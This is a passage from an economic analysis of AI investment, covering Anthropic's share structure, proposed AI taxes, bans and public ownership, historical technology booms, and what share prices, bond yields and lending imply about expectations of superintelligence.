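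Public shareholders can't vote such directors out either. A single Class F share, owned by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the single Class T share and can elect and remove a majority of the board. Neither share pays its holder anything.

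The trust's board majority probably depends on the founders' agreement. Ortutay reports that the trust alone chooses three of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control must agree. The trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. But the Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the company for 90 days.

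So far Anthropic's structure seems to have cost shareholders little. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public duties. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reported that it began trading in November at a value of $1.5 trillion, though nobody can know what an ordinary company with the same business would have been worth. Past technology companies with unequal voting shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to finance professor Jay Ritter's data in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But most of those founders used their control to pursue long-term profit, and the few listed public benefit corporations are far smaller than Anthropic.

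Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the debut valuation, they were worth about $75 billion that would otherwise have belonged to the other shareholders. Investors would lose more if the directors slowed the company down, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic won't slow development at the frontier unless the whole industry does.

### Taxes and shared profits

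The Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, is a contract that commits an AI company, before it has large profits, to giving away part of any profit above a very high threshold, set as a share of world output. If the clause covered 20% of profits above 1% of world output, or about $1.1 trillion a year, Nvidia would owe nothing on its present profit of $310 billion. A superintelligence company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe $180 billion, or 9% of its profit.

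Signing such a contract costs a company almost nothing today, and it might persuade voters that harsher measures are unnecessary. But a company that became rich enough for the contract to apply could move its profits to a business that never signed, or spend them on new data centres so that little profit remained. Present law allows any company to sign, but no government requires it and no leading lab appears to have done so.

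An ordinary profits tax is harder to avoid and can leave the incentive to invest intact. Since 2025, US companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of equipment at once, so at the 21% federal rate a profitable company that buys a $100 server saves $21 in tax immediately. It has then invested $79 of its own money and keeps 79% of the income, so its percentage return is the same as with no tax. (The earlier figure of $49 a year in required revenue assumed that the company spread the deduction over five years.) At a 50% rate, the company would invest $50 and keep half the income, so its return would still be unchanged. The government would collect half of any windfall from superintelligence.

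Investors lose if the tax rate rises after they have bought a server. A company that deducted the cost at 21% and then paid 50% tax on the income would keep 50 cents of each dollar of income instead of 79, which is 37% less than it expected.

A tax on AI revenue is simpler to collect but falls on unprofitable companies too. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" of about 3%. For the server that needs $45 a year, a 3% tax would be $1.35, or 9% of the owner's $15 return if customers won't pay more. Supporters of taxing AI or capital income argue that governments, which depend heavily on taxing wages, will need another source of money if AI lowers workers' share of income. Opponents say such taxes slow investment and push it abroad. Congress hasn't passed either kind of tax on AI specifically.

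### Public ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The shares would go into a public fund of nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). An independent commission would run the fund and could block company decisions it thought harmful to Americans (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). The fund would initially pay out 5% a year, about $1,000 for each person in the country.

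These payments would be hard to fund from the companies' cash. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had a combined $62 billion of free cash flow in the past twelve months, half of which is $31 billion. Unless Nvidia and others paid very large dividends, the fund would have to sell shares. The $1,000 payments would also use up the whole $350 billion, leaving nothing for the health care, education and housing that Sanders wants the fund to support.

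Sanders argues that the gains from AI shouldn't go only to a few wealthy corporations, and McNeal adds that the companies trained their models on material that ordinary people produced. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. The second effect would help the companies' lenders, but the bill, which hasn't become law, would halve every existing shareholder's stake. In theory a one-time tax doesn't discourage new investment, but investors would have to believe that Congress would never repeat it.

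### Bans and state control

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so, so it would include AGI as well as superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and people would face up to 20 years in prison, similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

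Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If courts agreed, the ban would threaten the $108 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic now collect, as well as their hopes for better AI. Another objection is that companies elsewhere would build what American ones couldn't. The sponsors would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent this.

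The bill hasn't become law, but Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would seriously harm Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes using AI to build better AI as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

A pause might be less costly to the leading lab. In the two-lab example, the better lab earned $5 billion a year above its running costs but spent $10 billion on training. If nobody could train a better model, that lab would keep the $5 billion and save the $10 billion until a foreign or open model caught up. Data-centre owners would fare worse, because labs would stop renting computing power for training while the chips kept ageing.

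Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can already make companies put government orders first. Taking over a company is harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress did create a state monopoly in 1946, when it gave the government ownership of all nuclear fuel, and it didn't let private companies build reactors until 1954. The Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes, so investors in a nationalised AI lab might get a fair price, but that price would probably leave out much of what they had hoped to earn later.

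Officials can also reduce a lab's sales without owning it. Anthropic put its stated purpose ahead of a customer, the Pentagon, when it sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

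### What an expected limit does to today's price

Suppose an AI stake will pay $100 in five years if AI stays near its present level, which has a 95% chance, and $2,100 if the company builds superintelligence, which has a 5% chance. The average payout is $200. Discounted at 15% a year, that is worth

(0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $2,100) ÷ 1.15⁵ ≈ $99

today, and superintelligence accounts for just over half of it. Each limit below changes the value if investors are sure it will apply.

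| Limit | Legal status in December 2026 | Value of the stake today |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $99 |
| Returns capped at 100 times a $100 investment | OpenAI removed its cap in 2025 | $99 |
| Returns capped at 10 times | Same | $72 |
| 5% of the stock goes to a public benefit fund | In force at Anthropic | $94 |
| Superintelligence arrives two years late | Directors may choose this now at OpenAI and Anthropic; a forced pause is only a bill | $87 |
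| Half of any return above 10 times goes to the public | Possible by contract; no known signatory | $86 |
| The public takes half the stock | Bill | $50 |
| Superintelligence is banned, and the stake pays $100 | Bill | $50 |

Public ownership and the ban cost investors the same amount in this example only because of the numbers chosen. Public ownership takes half the return in every outcome, so it also reduces the return of an investor who never expected superintelligence, while the ban takes only the extra $2,000.

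Investors don't know which bills will pass, so they would lower the stake's price according to how likely they thought the ban was. If they saw a 30% chance of the ban, the stake would lose 30% of the $50 difference and be worth about $85. To make it worth $99 again, the chance of superintelligence would have to rise from 5% to just over 7%. The chance of a ban or a seizure probably also rises as superintelligence gets closer, because voters and officials would have more to fear and more to gain. A stake that would pay $200 without superintelligence would also be worth $99 today, and the ban wouldn't reduce its value.

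## What investors earned from railways, electricity and fibre

Competition and bad timing have ruined investors in the past without any cap or ban, even when the technology they paid for became as useful as they had hoped.

### British railways in the 1840s

In 1847 British investors put about £44 million into railways, nearly as much as the national government's budget of about £50 million. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calls the episode perhaps the greatest technology mania in history. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts railway investment at its peak at 7% of national output and half of all investment in the economy. Seven percent of today's US economy would be about $2.3 trillion a year, roughly three times what the four biggest AI spenders plan to spend in 2026.

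The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York & North Midland Railway. Their original price was £50, and they rose to £120 and for some years paid a 10% dividend. By the end of 1849 they stood at £20, 60% below the original price and 83% below the peak. The dividends had been poor evidence of profit, because George Hudson, who controlled four of Britain's largest railway companies, paid dividends out of newly raised capital, according to *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025). Share prices recovered somewhat after 1849, but not enough to reward the people who had paid for the lines. *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country but "commercially, they are great failures".

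The railway companies had built too much. Parliament authorised 805 miles of line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Odlyzko argues that investors ignored trustworthy measures showing that demand would be too low. When share prices fell, the companies kept building, because they would earn a little from a finished line but nothing from an abandoned one. Investment in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845.

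Society probably did much better than the shareholders. Odlyzko puts the total investment at 15–20% of a year's national output. To give society a 5% return, the railways had to add only about 1% of output a year after running costs, through cheaper and faster transport, and those gains began as soon as trains ran. But the historian William Quinn told Harford that the bubble left Britain with a badly designed network, which still causes problems.

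Shareholders who held on did well from the railway mania of the 1830s, which was about half the size of the 1840s mania. Share prices collapsed then too, but the lines were making money a few years later. Odlyzko thinks this success encouraged the much worse investments of the 1840s. AI optimists' good record since 2025 is similar evidence, and it also comes from a period of smaller spending. A third boom, in the 1860s, was a disaster for investors, and Odlyzko says it is debatable whether society gained more than they lost.

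### Electricity in the United States

Electrification cost about 1.1% of US output a year between 1905 and 1925, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in 1882, but factories made their largest productivity gains from electricity in the 1920s. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites the economist Paul David's explanation that firms first had to reorganise. Many factories began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big savings came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

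A delay like this hurts investors more than society. A dollar that arrives in twenty years is worth 38 cents today at a 5% discount rate, but only 6 cents to an investor who requires a 15% annual return.

Electricity investors' returns depended partly on regulators. From 1907, US states began setting power companies' prices to allow a fair return on the money invested, which limited profits but also protected the companies from price wars. Shareholders in the holding companies that controlled many of these companies took far more risk. Samuel Insull's group, one of the largest, collapsed in 1932, even though most American city homes had electricity by then.

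### Fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US telecom companies spent about 0.8% of national output a year between 1996 and 2003. Odlyzko estimates that long-distance fibre networks alone cost on the order of $100 billion. In 2002 less than 3% of the fibre was in use. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt that year, and their shareholders lost almost everything.

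The cables stayed in the ground, and new owners could sell capacity cheaply because they had bought the networks for less than the construction cost. Online video and cloud computing grew on those networks later in the decade. Amazon, now one of the largest spenders on AI, opened AWS in 2006 and so gained from the earlier investors' losses.

### Nordhaus's 2.2%

In 2004 William Nordhaus tried to measure how much innovators keep across the US economy outside farming. He studied what he called Schumpeterian profits, which are the profits a firm makes from an innovation beyond an ordinary return on its capital.

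Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. From productivity, price and profit data for 1948–2001, he estimated that businesses at first kept about $7 of every $100 that innovations saved them in costs, and customers got the rest through lower prices. He also judged that this extra profit shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up, while customers kept benefiting.

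A simplified formula shows how the two numbers combine:

share kept = 7% × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + yearly erosion)

If an innovator's advantage erodes by 20% a year and the discount rate is about 9%, its share is 2.2%. Open-weight models now match the leading closed ones within months, so an AI lab's advantage may fade much faster. If it shrank by 75% a year, the lab's share would be under 1%.

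Nordhaus revised the study in 2005. Harford puts innovators' share of the gains at 3.7%, which may come from the revision, and calculates that everyone else gained 26 times as much. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) blamed the dot-com bubble on investors who forgot how small this share is. An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold expects to be rich, but gold becomes cheap once everyone can do it. In Nordhaus's example, the surge in internet-era productivity justified the roughly $6 trillion rise in technology companies' value between 1995 and 2000 only if the companies could keep 90% of the gain. If they kept 2.2%, it would have justified only about $150 billion.

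The 2.2% is an average over every kind of innovation, including those any rival can copy, such as a better way of running a warehouse. If innovators keep 1.3% of the gains from 99 innovations and 90% of the gains from one other of equal value, the average is still 2.2%. A patented drug or a dominant operating system can be such an exception. An investor who believes a single lab will control superintelligence expects a similar exception, which the average doesn't rule out.

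The 2.2% is profit left after the ordinary return on assets such as servers and buildings, which counts as a cost, so it doesn't measure how much of their spending investors recover. It is more useful for judging profits above that return, like Nvidia's. If AI added $3 trillion a year to US output, as Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimated, innovators who kept the historical average of 2.2% would make about $66 billion a year above an ordinary return. Nvidia's operating income was $77.5 billion in one quarter. So either Nvidia is a large exception, AI will add far more than $3 trillion a year, or those profits won't last.

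### AI spending as a share of US output

Goldman Sachs defended AI investment in October 2025 partly by arguing that it was below 1% of US output, whereas earlier technology booms had reached 2–5%, as Edwards reported. Advisor Perspectives (2025) put AI investment slightly higher that month, at 1.2–1.3% of output, but noted that the wider technology boom of the 1990s had raised investment by much more.

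The comparison no longer holds. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, the four biggest spenders' capital spending is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US output, but this includes spending outside the United States and on things other than AI. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of such spending happens in the United States, which would lower the share to 1.8%. Goldman's own estimate of AI-related capital spending in the United States is now about $600 billion a year, also 1.8% of output (方, 2026, *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*).

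Forecast spending for 2027 would put AI well inside Goldman's range. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, expect the four companies and Oracle to spend about $1.09 trillion worldwide that year, or 3.4% of US output. If 70% of that is spent in the United States, the American part would be 2.4% of output. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that US spending will average 3.6% of output a year from 2025 to 2032, up from 2.8% in a draft six months earlier. This assumes that developers finish 183 GW of data centres by 2032, which they may not.

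| Boom | Yearly average, share of national output | Highest estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | | 7% | FocusEconomics |
| US railroads, 1865–1890 | 2.4% | 6% | Van Nieuwerburgh; Advisor Perspectives |
| US electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| US interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| US telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.5% | Van Nieuwerburgh; Wachter and Wachter |
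| AI in the United States, late 2026 | | 1.8% | Calculated above |
| AI in the United States, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% | | Van Nieuwerburgh |

As a share of output, AI spending has passed the telecom boom and is approaching the average for American railroads, but remains well below the railway peaks. *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (Ahamed, 2026) compares it with the railroad boom of the 1870s, which amounted to 2–3% of output and ended in the crash of 1873.

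方 also reports a Goldman forecast that hyperscaler spending will peak at about 1.5% of US output in the fourth quarter of 2026 and then decline. The forecast was probably for the yearly increase in spending, because the level is already above 1.5% and Goldman expects it to keep rising. The four companies' quarterly spending rose by about $96 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, or 1.2% of US output when annualised. EconoTimes reports that Goldman expects the yearly increase to be largest in the first half of 2027.

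Building the data centres adds little to US growth because so much of the equipment is imported. Goldman thinks it adds only about 0.1 percentage points, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and imports nearly cancelled each other out in the third quarter. Americans' gain therefore has to come almost entirely from using the data centres.

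### Differences between AI and the earlier booms

Chips wear out in a few years, while railways and cables lasted for decades. At a 5% return, £100 of railway that lasts fifty years has to earn about £5.50 a year after running costs, and a $100 server that lasts five years has to earn about $23. AI spending therefore needs about four times as much annual income for the same outlay, and needs it soon.

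Short-lived assets also leave less behind after a crash. If the six companies in Goldman's sum left their $1.73 trillion of data centres idle for five years, the $1.21 trillion of hardware would be obsolete and the buildings would have about $345 billion of book value left, a fifth of the original total. Unused fibre could still be used when demand arrived. But a glut of chips would clear within a few years, while two railways serving the same towns could hold down each other's fares for decades. An AI crash would therefore waste more of the original investment but do less harm to later investors.

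Railway companies depended on money from investors like Brontë, while the biggest AI spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, started with large profits from advertising, software and shopping. They could lose a great deal on data centres without going bankrupt. This advantage is shrinking as capital spending uses up more of the cash from their operations.

Unlike railways, AI already does part of the research on its successors. If this led to rapid improvements in software, existing chips would do more work, but their owners would gain only if demand grew even faster. In the fibre boom, new optical equipment similarly let each cable carry many times more traffic, which helped internet users but made the glut worse.

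A technology that improves itself is also harder to forecast. Promoters of early railways could base their demand estimates on the existing traffic along a route, and Odlyzko finds that these estimates were very accurate in the 1830s. The only comparable starting point for superintelligence would be the wages of today's desk workers, but those leave out work nobody can do yet and are little help in predicting the price once several companies sell superintelligence.

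## What share prices, interest rates and lenders imply

Nobody can measure demand for superintelligence, but investors who buy AI shares, government bonds or data-centre debt have to put some value on the chance that it arrives, even if that value is zero. The prices they pay are the closest thing to a forecast from people with money at stake.

### Reading a share price backwards

A share is worth the present value of the profits it will bring its owner. If those profits grow at a steady rate for good, the calculation is short:

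value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

A company's market value can be used to estimate the future profits that would justify it, given assumptions about returns and growth. Anthropic began trading in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Suppose its investors want a return of 10% a year, receive nothing for five years, and expect profits to grow 4% a year after that. To justify that price, Anthropic must be worth $2.4 trillion after five years and earn about $145 billion in the sixth, nearly twice its run-rate revenue in October. If investors want 15%, it must earn about $330 billion that year.

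The price doesn't show what buyers believe. A guaranteed profit of $145 billion a year and a one-in-ten chance of $1.45 trillion a year have the same expected value, so a buyer who expects a good software business and a buyer who is betting on superintelligence can agree on a price of $1.5 trillion.

Unlike the other companies, Nvidia already earns most of the profit needed to justify its share price. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, put its market value at $4.49 trillion in March 2026. At the same 10% discount rate and 4% growth rate, that value requires $269 billion of profit in the following year, and Nvidia now earns about $245 billion a year after tax at 21%. It is unclear how long those profits will last. If competition cut them by 20% a year, the rate at which Nordhaus thought innovators' extra profits erode, Nvidia would be worth about $820 billion, less than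 a fifth of its March value.

### Goldman's $19 trillion

In November 2025 Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang of Goldman Sachs applied this kind of check to the whole AI sector. Companies in or close to the AI boom had gained over $19 trillion in value since ChatGPT came out, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*. That matched the top of Goldman's range for the extra capital income from AI, which had a central estimate of $8 trillion. Chip companies and private AI labs, whose gains are the easiest to credit to AI, had alone gained more than $8 trillion.

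Wilson and Chang named two mistakes that could lead investors to overpay. One is to price each company as a winner. If investors value three labs as though each will have 60% of the market, they are counting 180% of it. The other, which the Nvidia calculation tests, is to treat a temporary burst of profit as permanent. Wilson and Chang thought investors had made such mistakes in the 1920s and 1990s, although the inventions were real. Goldman's share analysts still didn't think valuations had reached bubble levels.

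The comparison is rough. The $19 trillion includes gains unrelated to AI, such as growth in ordinary advertising, and the $8 trillion leaves out profits from abroad. Both make AI shares look more overpriced than they are. But AI companies would have to share the $8 trillion with all other owners of capital, which has the opposite effect.

Goldman's $8 trillion figure corresponds to a 15% rise in output over a decade. At the same ratio, $19 trillion would require a rise of about 36%, or roughly three extra percentage points of growth every year. Even then, AI companies would have to receive all of the extra capital income.

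The gap has probably widened since. In November 2025 the three largest private labs were together worth almost $1 trillion, and a year later Anthropic alone was worth $1.5 trillion. AI shares also fell sharply in early November 2026, so the total for the sector is uncertain. Investors have stronger evidence of revenue than in 2025, but the evidence on productivity hasn't improved enough to support a figure much larger than $8 trillion.

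### Why explosive growth should raise interest rates

Share prices are a poor guide to how fast investors expect the economy to grow. In the formula above, raising growth from 4% to 10% adds nothing to a share's value if the required return also rises by six points, to 16%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, recommend watching long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates instead.

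People save partly to move money from good years to lean ones. Someone who earns $50,000 now and expects $500,000 in ten years has little reason to save and some reason to borrow. If most people expected that, there would be many borrowers and few lenders, and interest rates would rise. Economists write this as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and σ measures how readily people shift spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, 1% annual growth gives a real rate of 2%, and 30% growth gives 31%.

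A risk of human extinction also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. The main advantage of interest rates over share prices as a measure of expectations about AI is that extinction risk and rapid growth both raise rates, whereas extinction would wipe out the value of shares and rapid growth might increase it.

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with forecasters' ten-year growth expectations in up to 89 countries and found that rates rise with expected growth. However, forecasters didn't expect growth anywhere near 30% in any of those countries. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, in January 2023, they said low rates meant that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong.

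Anyone who thinks the markets are wrong can bet against them. An inflation-linked bond that pays $100 in 30 years sells for $41 at a real yield of 3% and for $17 at 6%, so a fund that expected yields to double could make a lot of money by shorting the bond. But yields might take years to rise, and the profit would be worthless if humanity went extinct.

People might also keep saving even if AI made them richer. If AI produced a treatment for ageing that cost $1 million in 2040, money would still be valuable then. The forum discussion *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* makes this objection, though one reply argues that new goods have historically weakened the link between growth and interest rates without overturning it.

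A larger problem is that the 31% applies only if investors are certain. Suppose the 30-year real yield would be 2.5% without advanced AI, and that there is some chance that by the time the bond pays out, an extra dollar will be worthless to its owner, because of either abundance or extinction. The bond's price falls in proportion to that chance, but the yield barely rises until the chance is large:

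| Chance that the payout is worthless | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 10.7% |

Yields near 3% are therefore strong evidence that bond investors don't think such a world is likely within 30 years. But we can't tell from yields whether investors put the chance at 2% or 12%, and a 12% chance would be enough to justify a great deal of AI spending by anyone who could keep the profits.

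Halperin made a similar distinction in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March. He thought a 30-year real rate of 2.75% ruled out the possibility that investors strongly expected 30% growth soon, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. He found it plausible that AI companies will make a lot of money in a boom like the late 1990s, without explosive growth.

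### Bond yields around AI releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how US government bond yields moved from six weeks before each major AI model release to six weeks after. The latest version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

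Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, when some outsiders already had access to the models. To see whether chance could explain it, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. After correcting for the number of different bonds tested, they found a change as large as the real one about 4% of the time using three weeks on either side of a release and 13% of the time using six weeks, so the longer window gives no firm result on its own.

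They then sorted the releases by how predictions changed on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters expected general AI sooner after 17 releases and later after 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17, and this time the result held for both windows (0.7% and 4%). It also held after controlling for economic news and after removing any single release. But 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025, many of the windows overlap, and dropping two or three well-chosen dates can make the result insignificant.

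Under the Ramsey rule, good news about AI should raise yields, but they fell. Using a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release cut either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the growth figure would add up to about 1.5 points, most of the usual 2% annual growth in US income per person. It is hard to believe that bond investors became that pessimistic about growth while AI kept beating forecasts.

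Other models explain the fall without pessimism. One, by the economist Caleb Maresca, is described in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In it, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero. The gains go to households that own risky assets, and the others expect to do worse, so they want safe bonds. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), made different assumptions and found that one-year rates would rise to 10–16%, because households would compete to own as much as possible before AI arrived.

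The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with Howard Kung and James Paron, also gives a reason to doubt that falling yields mean lower growth expectations. It suggests that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, which could lower yields. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. The total effect of AI news on yields may therefore be small.

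Around the releases, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they would have on random dates. That is odd if the releases changed investors' minds about AI, since Nvidia depends on AI far more than the US government does. The good news may already have been in Nvidia's price, or the effects of higher profits and higher discount rates may have cancelled out. Andrews and Farboodi also mention research on hedging. A programmer who fears losing her job to AI might buy AI shares as insurance, and pay more than their expected profits justify. If many people did so, estimates of future profits based on AI share prices would be too high.

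### Yields in 2026

Real yields have risen a good deal this year. The US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds on 20 August at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Expected inflation didn't cause the rise. Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026) reported in July that the bond market's ten-year inflation forecast was 2.28%, below its May peak.

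War is one cause of rising real yields. Econbrowser's *Real Yields Surging* (2026) reports that by July, 30-year real yields had risen by 0.55 points and ten-year yields by 0.69 points since the start of the US–Iran war. In the calculation above, bond investors would demand an extra 0.55 points if they raised their estimate of the chance of a worthless payout by about 15 percentage points. So a war can move yields enough to hide a large change in beliefs about superintelligence, or to be mistaken for one.

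AI may also be raising yields in a more ordinary way, through companies' heavy borrowing to build data centres. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) links the rise in real yields across major economies to bond sales by AI companies and governments. Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Is Fueling The Economy* attributes the rise more directly to the technology companies. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) is more doubtful. It argues that AI debt affects government borrowing costs most when investors treat it as a close substitute for government bonds, and that they increasingly don't.

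Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that government deficits, rather than AI borrowing, are keeping yields high. In the first week of November, AI shares fell on worries about data-centre permits and regulation, but yields hardly moved. Brooks reasons that yields should have dropped if AI borrowing had been holding them up. However, one week is limited evidence, and companies that have already committed to data centres would need to borrow even if their share prices fell.

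### Tests for a bubble

Economists also test for bubbles directly from the path of prices. The usual method checks whether a price rises faster the higher it gets:

change in price = a + b × last period's price

For an ordinary share price, which moves unpredictably, b is about zero. If b is clearly positive, price increases lead to further increases, as happens when people buy only because they expect to resell at a higher price.

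Wang and Chen proposed combining this test with four other kinds of evidence: estimates of fundamental value, a search for price patterns that typically precede crashes, measures of hype, and calculations of whether the data centres can pay for themselves. They concluded in May 2026 that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics", with the greatest risk in highly valued private labs, AI applications with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. But they based this on other people's evidence and ran none of the tests themselves. Their conclusion would also be hard to disprove, because some part of a boom almost always looks overpriced.

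Two other studies did run tests, with different results. Sarkar and Wells adjusted for the calm and turbulent periods in AI shares, which can distort the standard method's results, and still found widespread bubble behaviour. The signs were strongest in the current cycle for Alphabet and the chip manufacturer TSMC, while Nvidia's clearest episode ran from January to August 2024.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* that bubble tests mistake a useful new technology for a bubble. They simulated markets in which a new technology temporarily raised profits without any speculation, and the standard test detected a bubble in 93–100% of them. When they tested the part of actual share prices that productivity, IT investment and patents could not explain, they still found a bubble in US technology shares from December 1999 to March 2000, but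 none in the AI rally of 2020–2025.

That result is weaker for AI than for the dot-com years. A boom itself increases IT investment and patents, so removing their effect can also remove part of the bubble. Chen and colleagues say they haven't ruled out speculation, and Tesla and Apple still showed signs of a bubble individually. The two studies are compatible because Sarkar and Wells didn't examine whether rising profits explained the rising prices.

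Even a correct bubble signal wouldn't show when prices will fall. Wang and Chen cite research finding that, in past booms in single industries, a sharp price rise made a crash more likely but didn't necessarily lower the average return.

### Who lends, and who would lose

Morgan Stanley estimated that data centres worldwide would cost about $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, and that the hyperscalers' own cash would cover only $1.4 trillion. 赵 gives the bank's breakdown of the remaining $1.5 trillion:

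| Source of money, 2025–2028 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private credit | about $800bn |
| Corporate bonds | about $200bn |
| Securities backed by loans, leases or property | about $150bn |
| Other | about $350bn |

This estimate is out of date. The bank's newer forecasts for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone add up to $2.85 trillion for 2025 to 2027. Their free cash flow is shrinking, so the amount they need to borrow has probably grown.

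The type of loan determines who loses if a data centre fails. When Amazon sells a bond, it owes the money whatever happens to the data centre and can repay it from shopping and cloud profits, so its shareholders take the loss. Private credit means loans from investment funds rather than banks or public bond markets, and much of the funds' money comes from insurers and pension schemes. Such a fund might lend to a separate company that owns one data centre and leases it to a hyperscaler, an arrangement that keeps the debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The lender then depends on the lease and the value of the building and chips for repayment.

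Suppose the separate company builds a gigawatt for $42 billion and borrows 80% of the cost. If the tenant leaves and the data centre is worth only $20 billion, the owners lose their entire $8.4 billion investment and the lenders lose $13.6 billion. If it had borrowed half, the owners would have lost $21 billion and the lenders $1 billion. A lease that the tenant can't leave would shift most of the loss to the tenant. The length of the lease therefore matters as much as the size of the loan, and a loan that lasts longer than the lease is dangerous because chips lose value quickly.

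Higher interest rates threaten the companies less than lenders who stop lending. If the six companies in Goldman's calculation borrowed half of their $1.73 trillion, an extra percentage point of interest would cost them about $9 billion a year, or 2% of the revenue they need. But an AI lab that spends twice what its customers pay has to stop operating once nobody will fund it, and the data center owners it rents from then lose a tenant.

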